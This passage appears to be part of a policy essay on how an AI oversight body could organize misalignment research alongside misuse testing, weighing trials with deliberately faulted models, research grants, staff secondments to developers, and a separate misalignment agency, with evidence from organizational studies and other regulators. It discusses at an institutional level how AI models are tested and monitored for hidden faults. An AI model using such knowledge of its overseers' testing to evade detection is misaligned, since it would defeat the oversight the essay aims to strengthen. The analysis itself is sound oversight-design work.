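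For misuse testing, a trial takes up the time of the staff assigned to it. Managers know the maximum staff time in advance, which should make it easier to plan around. They would still need a rule for emergencies, or a serious cyber attack could end every trial early. The rule might let them borrow the staff for a month if they then extend the trial by a month.

The team also needs to know whether it is improving. A series of clean results won't show this, so the trial should include some models with planted faults and some without. It should also repeat the tests on at least one older model, because otherwise a change in results might come from the models, not the testers.

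### Outside grants

Grants let an oversight body pay for exploration without using many of its own testers. They also pay for discoveries that other organizations can use too, which addresses the problem Levinthal and March called overlooking distant places.

Lavie, Kang and Rosenkopf (2011) provide some indirect support in *Balance Within and Across Domains*, a study of software firms' alliances. They argue that firms that use separate units, or alternate between periods of exploration and exploitation, must still divide resources and manage conflicting routines. The firms in their study did not typically benefit from balancing exploration and exploitation within what they call the function domain. Firms could do better by exploring in one domain while exploiting in another, and this mattered more for larger firms. The comparison with a grant programme is loose, because firms join alliances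 to improve their own performance.

The UK institute's testers would need time to learn from the alignment research it already funds. If a tester spent one day a month on each of the 60 projects, this would take about three full-time people out of a technical staff of more than 100, so misuse testing would lose little. Without that time, the institute could end up funding good papers whose methods nobody on its staff can use.

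### Secondments

A secondment gives a tester practice that the oversight body can't provide. Someone who spent six months with a developer's alignment team could study training records and learn from specialists, then bring different ideas back. Newcomers had a similar effect in March's simulation, where moderate turnover kept an organization from agreeing too soon.

If ten of a hundred testers were away at any time, the body would lose a tenth of its capacity and would probably be sending the people it could least spare. Some might take a job with the developer. Others might return with the developer's assumptions, which would reduce the variety the body hoped to gain. It could spread the risk by also sending people to universities and independent evaluators.

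The evidence here is weaker than for a separate team, because it comes mostly from simulations in which exchanging beliefs takes no time or effort. How long people stay probably matters too. Outside investigators produced an important report after six days at OpenAI, but a tester would need longer than that to become skilled in a new method.

### A second body with another mandate

A government could set up a second body to study only misalignment. Its staff would not have to show that their work was more rewarding than cyber testing, and the people who decided their promotions would not all have made their careers in cyber testing. In a market, new firms can replace rigid ones, but a government would have to create the new body itself.

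This is the most expensive option. Both bodies would need computing power, security clearances and access to models, and would compete for the same few specialists. The existing body's misuse testing might change little at first, but it could lose staff and perhaps part of its next budget.

The older body might also stop looking for misalignment because the newer one already does. That would be a serious loss if the clearest evidence of misalignment kept appearing in cyber tests, where only the older body would see it.

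The closest evidence comes from other regulators, and it is mixed. The nuclear industry's own institute worked alongside the NRC after Three Mile Island, but that doesn't show how much it improved safety. The IAEA's experience with national intelligence services before 1991 shows that another body may not pass on what it knows. A second AI body would need a legal duty to exchange findings with the first, and both would need staff with enough time to read them.
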